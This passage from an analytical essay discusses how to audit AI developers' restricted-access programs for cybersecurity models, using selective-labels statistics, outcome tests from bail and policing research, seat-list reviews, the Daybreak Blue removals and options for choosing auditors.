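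Suppose 20 unqualified partners apply and reviewers approve three. The observed approval rate is 15%, and the true rate for similar applicants is probably between 3% and 38%. The share of the program's grants that are wrongful also depends on how many real applicants are unqualified. If 100 of the 2,000 real applicants were unqualified and reviewers approved 15% of them, 15 of the program's 1,400 grants would be wrongful, or about 1%. To find out why the three partners were approved, the auditor would read their decision records, as the NRC and the state regulators did after GAO's test.

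Impostors may succeed more often than these partners, who can't lie about their experience. Testing the program against forged documents would probably require a public body with legal authority for undercover work, such as GAO.

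## Judging whether the decisions were right

A program can pass every test described so far and still have bad criteria. If the invented program's two-year rule keeps out capable young firms without stopping any attackers, reviewers who apply it perfectly will wrongly reject those firms every time. To judge the criteria as well as the reviewers, an auditor needs to know what approved applicants did with the model and what denied applicants would have done with it.

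### What nobody sees after a denial

After granting access, the developer can count misuse flags (warnings that a user may have broken the rules), withdrawals of access, and defensive results such as software flaws that the user found and fixed. All three measures are imperfect. A flag may be a false alarm, and a withdrawal may be unrelated to misuse. For example, Constantin reported that ENISA lost its access to Mythos after a US export order.

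A denial produces no comparable evidence. Denied applicants may keep using the ordinary models, but Anthropic says the safeguards on those models block most cybersecurity work, so even an honest tester could trigger them repeatedly.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives examples from other fields. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees only the work of people it hires.

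Suppose a program approved 1,400 of 2,000 applicants, and 14 of those approved misused the model. If the program had approved everyone, the misuse rate would have been between 0.7%, if none of the 600 denied applicants misused the model, and 30.7%, if all of them did. The outcomes for approved applicants alone can't narrow that range.

The usual remedy is to find approved applicants who resemble the denied ones and assume both would have behaved alike. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), precise estimates of this kind require that the records capture whatever links the decision to the outcome, and that every type of applicant has some chance of approval. An access program could easily violate both conditions. A reviewer may have denied a firm because its reference sounded evasive on the phone, without writing that down. And if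 the program denies every firm from a certain country, there are no approved firms from that country to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete.

### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for double standards that requires outcome data only for approved applicants. The foreclosure objection to the Boston mortgage study used the same reasoning. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain that borrowers held to the same standard should repay equally often, even if one group of applicants is less creditworthy on average. Similarly, a developer may be holding rivals to a stricter standard if the rivals it admits cause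 less trouble than the customers it admits.

The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't have to know everything the reviewers considered, which was constantly disputed in the Boston study. But it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a program approves everyone whose estimated risk of misuse is below 2%.

| | Applicants at 0.1% risk | Applicants at 1.5% risk | Average misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
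| Group A | 90 | 10 | 0.24% |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 0.80% |

Group A's average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.24%. The program would appear stricter with group A under the outcome test, although it applied the same limit to both groups. A double standard changes how risky an applicant the program will accept, but the test compares averages, which also depend on how many very safe applicants each group has. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

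The test can also miss a double standard, as in Browne and Tootell's mortgage example. Suppose group B has another 20 applicants at 1.8% risk, and reviewers deny them all but would approve anyone in group A with the same risk. The approved members of group B still average 0.80%, so the test suggests that the program favors group B.

### Estimating the standard from police searches

Simoiu and colleagues tried to fix the test by estimating the search threshold directly. Their threshold test assumes that a police officer judges how likely a driver is to be carrying contraband and searches the car if that likelihood exceeds the threshold, which may differ by the driver's race. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

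| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers apparently searched Black drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test disagreed. Searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against Black drivers, because it estimated that officers required a 6% chance of finding contraband before searching them and a 9% chance before searching white drivers. One likely reason for the disagreement is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because the officer thought contraband was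 visible, and those searches usually succeed more often. Simoiu and colleagues thought the threshold test was more likely to be right but said they couldn't be sure.

The method has to estimate three things for each group in each department: the average risk, how widely the risk varies, and the threshold. The data provide only two numbers, the search rate and the success rate, so the model also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of risk and pools information across departments. Gaebler and Goel (2024) warn in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the estimates are sensitive to the form of the model, which Goel helped invent. An access program with one review team and a handful of known misuses would have too little data for such a model.

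Gaebler and Goel's simpler test indicates discrimination against a group only if the group has a lower approval rate and its approved members also have better outcomes. In the example with 20 extra applicants, group B has the lower approval rate (100 of 120, against 100 of 100) but more misuse, so the test is inconclusive. It avoids the outcome test's false finding of discrimination but still misses the 20 unfair denials. Applied to 2.8 million California police stops, the test found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

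Gaebler and Goel prove that when the test reports discrimination, it is right under one main condition: as risk rises, one group's share of the applicants at each level of risk must either only rise or only fall. This is likely if reviewers find both groups about equally hard to judge. An access program may not meet the condition, because reviewers often know more about customers than about strangers.

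Approval rates and outcomes can both suggest bias against the wrong group. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search blue drivers who have at least a 25% chance of carrying contraband, but require a 30% chance for red drivers. Yet they search red drivers more often (71% against 64%) and find contraband on them less often (39% against 44%), which looks like bias against red drivers. The rates mislead because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart than guilty and innocent red ones.

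### Learning from lenient reviewers

Another fix is to compare reviewers who grant different shares of requests. In the earlier example of random assignment, Reviewer 7 granted 170 of 200 requests and Reviewer 12 granted 120 of 200. Reviewer 7's 50 extra grants went to the kind of applicant Reviewer 12 would have denied. If three of Reviewer 7's approved applicants misuse the model and one of Reviewer 12's does, the 50 borderline applicants account for the two extra cases, a misuse rate of 4%, compared with 0.8% for the other 120.

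An auditor with far more requests than this could repeat the calculation separately for customers and other applicants. If borderline customers misused the model more often than other borderline applicants, the program was probably more lenient with customers.

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this approach in Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign bail judges almost at random. Among defendants whom judges only just decided to release, white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended. The judges had therefore taken bigger risks on white defendants. A simple comparison of averages had suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

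The method can also estimate how denied people would have behaved. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) extrapolated from misconduct among people released by lenient New York City judges to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They concluded that 62% of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants, or 4.2 of 6.8 percentage points, came from unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

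Suppose reviewers in an access program grant 60%, 75% and 90% of requests, and the misuse rates among the applicants they approve are 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.1%. Extending this linear trend to 100% approval gives a misuse rate of 1.3% for all applicants. That implies a rate of about 2.5% among those the strictest reviewer denied, since 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 1.3%. The estimate is least reliable for applicants whom even the most lenient reviewer denied, and those applicants may be the most dangerous.

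The calculation for Reviewers 7 and 12 also assumes that Reviewer 7 would approve everyone Reviewer 12 approves, which is false if they distrust different kinds of applicants. The New York method doesn't need this assumption.

A more basic objection is that reviewers may have aims other than the outcome being measured. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2024) shows that outcome tests are logically invalid under a flexible model in which decisions depend only loosely on that outcome. OpenAI also considers an applicant's value to cybersecurity, so it could properly accept more risk from a company that protects hospitals than from a hobbyist. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* argues that the tests can still show that someone is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the required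 outcome. An auditor who got that result would have to find out what else influenced the decisions.

Outcome tests also fail to detect reliance on accurate stereotypes. If startups were riskier on average, a reviewer who marked down every startup for that reason could pass the test, even if the program's rules required judging each firm separately.

### Rare misuse and uneven monitoring

All these methods require enough cases of misuse to count. If the risks for groups A and B are yearly, there is a 35% chance that nobody in either group misuses the model in a given year. An auditor would need about 2,600 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a risk of 0.24% and one of 0.80%.

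Counting incidents is almost useless for the worst harms. If each of 1,400 grants carried a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of leading to a major attack, about 99% of years would pass without one. If the chance were ten times higher, 87% still would. An auditor can therefore learn very little about which program is safer from a year without a major attack. Simple counts also give an attack on a power grid the same weight as a shared password. Weighting incidents by severity is more sensible, but then one or two events would determine the result.

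Flags are more common, but they depend on whom the developer watches. Suppose 10 of 1,000 newcomers and 10 of 1,000 customers misuse the model. Staff check the activity of half the newcomers and a tenth of the customers, and they recognize every misuse they see. On average they will catch five newcomers and one customer, so newcomers will look five times as risky. The developer may then watch newcomers even more closely.

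If staff chose whom to check at random within each group, the auditor can divide by the share checked and get 10 for both. If they chose users who already looked suspicious, this correction fails. The developer should therefore check a random sample of every group as well as any targeted checks it makes. The bail studies face a similar difficulty. In the New York study, Arnold and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could contribute to differences in measured misconduct.

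Even a uniform rule can flag some groups more often than others. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes monitoring users of biology models for results that don't fit their stated purpose. Virus-like proteins would fit the work of someone developing an influenza vaccine, but would prompt a closer review if the user were studying mitochondrial genomes. The approach is reasonable, but a large institute with a broadly worded purpose would get fewer flags than a small laboratory with a narrow one. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before anyone loses access. Auditors should likewise count confirmed misuse separately from flags.

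### Finding out about denied applicants

A developer could give some borderline applicants limited trial access. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on decision-makers who choose some cases partly to learn their outcomes. Suppose 60 applicants narrowly fail the criteria, and the developer gives 30 of them, chosen at random, two months of closely monitored access to work on their own systems. The auditor could then see how many flaws those 30 found and fixed.

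The trial would reveal much less about misuse. If thirty users caused no incidents, the misuse rate could still be nearly 10%, and an attacker could behave well until the trial ended. For the most dangerous capabilities, even a trial would be too risky.

Experts can also review denied cases and estimate what would have happened if access had been granted. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It uses standard measures for cases whose outcomes are certain and experts' imperfect estimates for the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree, although the experts could all be making the same mistake. An auditor could test the experts by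 giving them some approved cases with the outcomes hidden. This would show whether they can predict defensive results, but probably not whether they can predict rare attacks.

If another developer with similar criteria later approves 40 of 100 firms that a program turned away, the auditor should reread those 40 files. The denials may still have been right, since the firms may have improved in the meantime or the other developer may be careless. Rules also change, as Anthropic's did in October, so a firm that failed in the summer might have been approved later without changing anything.

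This check works only if the programs decide independently. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share lists of users who have lost access for misuse, which would make it harder for a real offender to move to another program. But sharing lists would also spread one developer's mistakes to the others, and their denials would then look like confirmation that the first decision was right.

### Putting a cost on each error

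Better evidence still wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an approach that assigns costs both to outcomes, such as a new crime, and to decisions, such as keeping someone in jail. For access, a simple rule would be to approve an applicant if:

p × L < V

Here p is the chance of misuse, L is the harm it would cause, and V is the expected benefit of giving the applicant access. The highest acceptable p is V / L, so a 2% limit means treating the harm from one misuse as 50 times the benefit of one grant.

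Groups A and B together have 60 applicants at 1.5% risk of misuse. Approving all 60 would bring 60 units of benefit and, on average, 0.9 misuses. If each misuse does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 45 units and approval is worthwhile. If each does 500, the expected harm is 450 units and the risk limit for approval falls to 0.2%. The program would then turn away about 59 harmless applicants to prevent roughly one misuse.

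The developer should choose these values and write them down before the audit so that the auditor can check whether reviewers apply them evenly. If a program denies a small laboratory with a 1% risk of misuse but approves a large customer with a 3% risk, it needs to show that the customer's access would bring much more benefit or that the customer's misuse would do less harm.

### How much caution is justified?

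The case for caution is that a severe attack could hurt thousands of people who never accepted the risk, while a firm denied access can often apply again. Feldman and colleagues call access to biology tools "a privilege, not a right" and see little reason for people outside research institutions to use tools that could help design pandemic agents. Developers also can't foresee every danger. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross its risk threshold, but cited uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools as one reason for a phased release (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

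But denials leave flaws unrepaired and may not stop attackers. The same article quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, criticizing the government action that took Fable 5 offline. After reviewing an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, he said he had found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. That shutdown affected everyone, but his argument also applies to individual denials. If four out of five attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere, a denial would prevent only a fifth of the expected harm. L would fall from 500 to 100, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.2% to 1%.

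Reviewers may also deny access because they fear blame, since an attack that follows a grant is easier to see than the flaws a denied firm would have fixed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation. If access reviewers feel similar pressure, they will deny more applicants than the developer would if it weighed the harm from wrongful grants against the harm from wrongful denials.

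The argument for caution is strongest when no other available model has the same dangerous capability, and it weakens as comparable models spread. Even when the argument is strong, it justifies making the criteria stricter, not denying applicants who meet the existing ones. A developer that thinks two years' experience is too little can require four and defend that choice. If reviewers instead reject qualified firms just to be safe, applicants can't know the real standard, and each reviewer may apply a different one.

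## Reviewing access after it is granted

A grant of access that was correct when it was made can go out of date, for example when the engineer who needed the model changes jobs or a new owner buys the firm. Rereading the original decision would not reveal the problem, because the approval was right at the time. A privileged-access review of the kind used in computer security would reveal it.

First, someone lists every account that holds a powerful permission. A person who knows the work and is responsible for it, usually a manager, then confirms which holders still need the permission. An administrator removes it from the others, and the organization keeps the list, the manager's responses and proof of the removals so that an outsider can check them later.

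### What the standards require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must use, covers these reviews under two controls. Under account management (AC-2), an organization must name account managers, tell them when a user leaves, moves or no longer needs access, and review all accounts regularly. Under least privilege (AC-6), an additional control is to check whether users still need their privileges and remove those they don't. If a user moves to a job that doesn't need the same privileges, their account can pass the first review, because they still work there, but fail the second.

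NIST lets each organization set its own review intervals. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) and the FBI's policy for criminal justice data, reproduced by myctrl.tools, show what two agencies chose. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, sets its own interval and requires management to confirm that the remaining access is appropriate. ISO 27001, an international information security management standard, requires organizations to review and remove access rights under their own policy.

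| Rules | How often to review accounts | Deadline when someone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Organization decides | Organization decides |
| U.S. Department of Education | Monthly for high-impact systems, quarterly for others | One business day |
| FBI criminal justice policy | At least yearly | One day to notify account managers |
| PCI DSS | At least every six months | Immediate removal |
| ISO 27001 | Organization decides | Organization decides |

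Anthropic accepts an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence that an applicant has a security program, but the certificate alone doesn't show how often the applicant checks its accounts. A yearly review is probably too slow for restricted AI models, since developers have been replacing models and changing access tiers every few months.

To test these controls, an outside auditor compares lists that different departments keep. In a worksheet from AT&T (2018), based on an older version of AC-2, the assessor examines active accounts, recently departed staff, recently disabled accounts and last login dates, and interviews the people who manage the accounts. The auditor can look up departed staff in the system to find late removals, and look for an employee behind each account to find accounts that belong to nobody. The auditor should also take some names that the last review marked for removal and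 check when they lost access, because a manager can identify the right people without anyone then removing their access.

### Forty seats at one bank

Developers often approve an organization and let its administrators decide which people get seats. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. Administrators can add people without a new application, but in these two tiers they may add only members of the team named in the original application. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access automatically covers every user, including people who don't work in security, such as bookkeepers.

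Suppose the invented Harrow Bank has permission for its security testing team to use a restricted model on the bank's own systems. It has 40 seats. The auditor compares them with the personnel records and the team's current staff list:

| Who holds the seat | Seats | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Current members of the testing team | 29 | Keep, once the team's manager confirms the need |
| Former employees | 6 | Remove, and check for use after they left |
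| Employees outside the approved work | 5 | Remove |
| Total | 40 | Remove 11, keep 29 |

The developer was right to approve Harrow, and 40 seats would be well within a limit of 75. Yet more than a quarter of the seats should be removed. The original application might have shown signs of this problem, because Anthropic asks in-house testing teams for their approximate headcount. If Harrow had written "about 30", the auditor would want to know who held the other ten seats.

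Suppose four of the six former employees stopped using the model before they left. The Department of Education disables accounts after 90 days without use, or 30 for its most important systems, and such a rule would eventually remove those four. It would not remove the two who still use the model, or the five colleagues who use it every day for unapproved work. Those five may have a good reason, such as investigating fraud, and the bank can ask the developer to widen its approval, but the five should lose access in the meantime.

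Removing someone's name may not end their access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, access through its API depends on a key that belongs to a project, so a former employee who copied the key may be able to use it until the bank replaces it. Anthropic limits this risk by making keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and it doesn't allow keys in the higher tiers. OpenAI also warns that turning off automatic account creation in a workspace doesn't remove existing members. The auditor should therefore check the developer's logs for any successful requests made after the removal date from the 11 accounts or with their old keys.

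Harrow knows who has left, and the developer knows which accounts are active, so neither can do the review alone. Anthropic tells customers to "treat each grant like any other privileged access", but doesn't say on its program page how often they should review their seats. A developer could require a signed seat list every quarter and suspend organizations that don't send one. The auditor would then visit a random sample of organizations and repeat the comparison.

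### Changes that a seat list misses

If a foreign competitor bought Harrow, the bank's seat list, staff and systems would be the same the next day. But the new owner might be subject to a law that could force it to hand over access, which was one of Anthropic's October grounds for denial. A program should require approved organizations to report a change of control before it happens, and then decide the request again using the new owner's details. An auditor can check for unreported changes by comparing the list of approved organizations with company registers and acquisition news.

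Use on behalf of clients is harder to detect, because the same approved tester may work on the firm's own network and a client's on the same day. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to an organization's internal security work and rules out security services for outside customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and treats serving customers without it as grounds for removal from the program. The auditor could compare a firm's client contracts with the systems it tested. An obvious firm to check first is a ten-person testing firm that uses the model all day but has little software of its own.

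Cloud companies that resell a model add another set of records. An organization that Anthropic has approved can link up to ten Amazon or Google cloud accounts and add one later without a new application. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service but still approves the customers itself. The auditor should match the developer's approvals with the cloud company's list of accounts that can use the model, and ask the customer who uses each account. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic currently limits the program there to customers it has exempted from data retention. For those customers, the auditor may find no stored prompts to examine.

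The review should also cover the developer's own staff, who are easy to overlook because they never applied for access. An employee may be able to use a model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets, and in the earlier comparison of accounts with recorded grants, 45 of the 60 unmatched accounts belonged to employees. NIST's definition of an organization's users includes contractors, guest researchers and people on loan from elsewhere, and the developer's list of staff with access should include them too. Each entry needs a purpose and an end date, and nobody should confirm their own access. The developer could require two people to approve the most sensitive actions, such as switching off a model's safeguards. NIST suggests rotating that duty to make collusion harder.

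Safety researchers need broad access, often at short notice. Approving a whole project at once would spare them a new request for each experiment and still leave a record to review when the project ends.

### Old approvals and new models

When a developer releases a stronger model, it has to decide whether existing users can have access. When Anthropic transferred Glasswing members in October without a new application, it also transferred members of its older verification program. Both groups gained access to newer models and kept their existing terms for the models they already used. OpenAI was stricter about its top tier, Daybreak Red. According to its August help page, earlier approvals under Trusted Access for Cyber did not carry over to that tier.

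Carrying approvals over to a new model has advantages. The developer already knows these users, and a defender in the middle of repairing a power company's software shouldn't lose access because a program's name changed. But the original reviewer weighed the applicant against the abilities of an older model, so that judgement doesn't cover a new model that can do more harm.

An auditor can estimate how many carried-over organizations fall short of the current criteria by checking a random sample of their files. If a program carried over 150 organizations and six of the 50 sampled fall short, about 18 of the 150 probably would. These are not wrongful grants if the program's rules exempted existing members, but the developer should still record who approved the exemption and why, and set a date for reviewing those organizations under the current criteria.

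### The Daybreak Blue removals

On August 19, 2026, people with individual Daybreak Blue access wrote on OpenAI's forum that it had disappeared. By the next day, OpenAI had explained on its help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It called this its own error and apologized. Users who received an email about it could reapply under OpenAI's current requirements, but the company did not guarantee that they would regain access.

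A post in OpenAI's name in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* described "a limited set of users" and said the company had emailed them. Neither statement gives the number of accounts or explains the fault.

Users have described further problems, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Several said they lost access without notice, though some emails may have arrived later. One person reported losing access a day after getting it. Another wrote that OpenAI's system marked the verification as failed even though the identity check had succeeded, and that three attempts locked the user out. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month described reapplying as instructed and being ineligible under the new check. Support staff reportedly said they could not restore the old result or change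 the new one. People who got back in without trouble had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how common these failures were.

OpenAI's explanation fits two different events. The fault may have approved people who didn't meet the requirements, in which case the removals corrected those approvals. Or it may have corrupted the records of people who did qualify, and OpenAI withdrew access they should have kept. The first seems more likely because OpenAI asked for new applications instead of restoring the old approvals, but the public statements don't settle it.

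An auditor would have asked OpenAI:

1. When did the fault begin, and how did OpenAI identify the affected accounts? Users were already complaining of lost or stuck verification by August 6, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, although that may have been a separate problem.
2. Did each person meet the requirements in force at the time of the original approval?
3. Did OpenAI remove every affected account, or did some users get an exception?
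4. Did people who reapplied face stricter rules than people who had kept their access? Existing users had until September 1 to set up a physical security key, and OpenAI later moved the deadline to October 1. Someone reapplying in August may have needed the key immediately.
5. How many people regained access, how long did it take, and why did the others fail?

The answers to the second and fourth questions would separate OpenAI's mistakes from its corrections. Suppose 400 people lost access and all reapplied, and 250 passed, 90 failed a requirement that had applied to them from the start, and 60 failed only a newer one. OpenAI should not have granted access to the 90. The 60 were correctly granted access but lost it because of a fault that wasn't theirs, which OpenAI could have avoided by giving them the same deadline as everyone else.

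It could also have left access on for a few days while people verified again. That would have been reasonable if the fault had only lost some paperwork, but much less so if it had let in people whose identities nobody had checked.

### Why reviewers approve long lists

A manager who has to confirm that 400 people still need access will often approve them all without reading the list. Most of them do need it, so careful checking feels like a waste of time, and the manager may not know what many of them do. Unnecessary access also usually draws no complaints, but someone who loses access they need will complain the same day.

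Good measurements of this habit in access reviews are hard to find, but experiments on visual search provide indirect evidence. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The percentages don't apply to access reviews, because reading names is a different task, but errors in an access list are also rare.

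An auditor can look for signs that managers are confirming access without checking it. One sign is system timestamps showing that a manager confirmed 400 seats in three minutes, or less than half a second per seat. Another is a team that loses several people a year but whose reviews never remove anyone.

One countermeasure is to plant errors. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In an access review, the auditor could add ten false entries to the list, such as former employees whose accounts no longer work, and see how many the manager catches. Suppose the manager removes four of the ten, along with 12 real seats. If the manager catches real errors at the same 40% rate, the list contained about 12 / 0.4 = 30 unjustified seats, and about 18 remain.

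Ten planted entries give only a rough estimate of the manager's true detection rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The entries also have to be as hard to spot as real errors, because an obvious one, such as someone everyone remembers leaving last week, would make the manager look more careful than they are. Planted accounts must never have working access, in case the manager approves them.

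Shorter lists also help. The manager could review only people who have joined, moved or stopped using the model since the last review, and check the full list once a year. Answering "What did this person use the model for last month?" takes more thought than ticking a box, and the auditor can compare the answer with the logs.

With expiry by default, each seat ends on a set date unless a manager renews it and gives a reason, so a seat that nobody reviews lapses. NIST has a similar control for temporary accounts, which the system removes or disables after a fixed period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". At Harrow, a 90-day expiry would have ended the six former employees' access, as long as nobody renewed their seats automatically.

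The main danger is that a seat expires while its holder is responding to an attack. The developer can reduce this risk by sending warnings two weeks ahead and allowing a short emergency extension, which it records and reviews afterwards. Managers can also renew every seat without reading the list, just as they approve everything now, so the auditor should plant errors in the renewal lists as well.

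## Who audits, what they may see and what follows

Rereading denied applications, sending test requests and planting errors in a seat list all require an auditor who has access to the files and no reason to soften the results. A developer could use its internal audit team or pay an outside firm. A regulator could do the work under a law. So could an office that works for a legislature, such as GAO, or an inspector general, who oversees a government agency from within and also reports to Congress.

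| Auditor | What it can read | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Almost everything the developer has | Works for the company it judges | Frequent checks and tracing the cause of errors |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Wants to be hired again | A yearly audit with a public report |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Needs a law, staff and distance from politics | Comparing developers and ordering corrections |
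| Legislature's office or inspector general | Government files, including classified ones | Slow, and may not reach the developer's files | Decisions that officials make or influence |

### The developer's own auditors

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what these auditors could examine into models, the systems around them, and governance. Access decisions could fall under systems, which include controls on who can use unreleased models, or under governance, which covers who has the right to decide what.

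Gomez and colleagues expect the findings of governance audits to stay valid longest, because decision rules usually change slowly. Access programs are an exception, since developers have been changing the programs' rules every few months. The paper also describes rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which would have suited OpenAI's removal of individual Daybreak Blue accounts in August.

An internal team is least convincing when it investigates favoritism. If a company is suspected of favoring an investor, the auditors would be reporting to a board that the investor may have helped choose. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, does not count internal audit as independent. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have an internal chief auditor plan the work and bring in outside specialists.

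### Who pays the outside firm

Under the Brundage proposal, an auditor's fee may not depend on its findings, and the lead auditor may not own shares in the developer. Audit firms should also avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other professions set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees coming from one client, but there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm could easily exceed it.

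An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how payment affects auditors. In *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the payment rule may not explain the whole effect. AI developers could adopt all of these changes by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random, pays them a fixed fee and has some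 of their work repeated.

Access audits have a further conflict of interest because many of the security testing and accounting firms on the proposal's list of possible auditors want restricted models for their own work. A firm that is waiting for Anthropic to approve its Red Team Access application should not judge how Anthropic handles such applications. The audit contract should require the firm to disclose every access request it has made, and someone outside the developer should decide any request it makes during the audit or in the year after it.

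A regulator has neither problem, but *Frontier AI Auditing* expresses doubt that governments can hire enough AI experts or keep up with the industry. It proposes private auditors under a public body that sets standards and can revoke their accreditation. AI expertise matters less for access audits, because bank examiners already have the skills to compare two application files, with some help from a security specialist.

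### How far existing audit proposals reach

The Brundage proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last column of the table below applies them to access decisions.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors rely on | What it could add for access decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Largely the company's own statements | Confirmation that written rules exist |
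| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, interviews and direct evidence | A test of whether reviewers followed the rules in a sample |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any decision, and continuous access to relevant messages | A good chance of finding unrecorded interventions |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods designed to catch deliberate deception | A good chance of finding forged or deleted records |

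In January, the paper described only level 1 as achievable immediately. It expressed hope of reaching level 2 by the middle of 2026 and called the dates for the two highest levels uncertain.

The proposal would let auditors see the records they need to audit access, namely decision logs, meeting notes, approval emails and request tickets. But the audits would cover only four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check a developer's practices against its own safety and security policies. If the developer has promised in those policies to vet everyone who gets a hacking model, wrongly granting access would fall within the audit as a failure to control misuse. But the auditor could ignore a case where reviewers keep a qualified rival waiting for five months, because none of the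 four risks clearly applies.

The scope would therefore have to widen to cover denials and favoritism, but the extra work is modest. One person spending two hours on each of the 300 files in the earlier sampling plan would finish in about 15 weeks.

Calls for audits have so far concentrated on models. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking the Senate to require independent audits of AI models. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and a board-level committee that reviews their controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The controls Duball describes cover what models can do and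 whether they stay under control, but not who gets to use them.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

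None of these laws appears to regulate whom a developer admits to an access program, though they could apply indirectly to some wrongful grants of access. If a developer's published framework says that only vetted defenders may use a certain model, an Illinois auditor could reasonably ask for proof of the vetting. In California or New York, a wrongful grant would probably come to light only if it led to a reportable incident. Wrongful denials would probably go undetected under all three laws, because they break no safety promise.

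A developer could bring its denials of access under the Illinois audit by stating in its framework that it decides requests consistently and without regard to commercial ties. Few developers are likely to do this unless customers or regulators push for it, because they would face scrutiny that their competitors avoid.

### Reading confidential files

Much of the sensitive material in an access file belongs to the applicant. A hospital may have described systems it hasn't repaired, and a testing firm may have attached client contracts. The developer shouldn't give this material to an auditor on its own authority, so the application form should tell applicants that an auditor may read their file under a duty of confidentiality.

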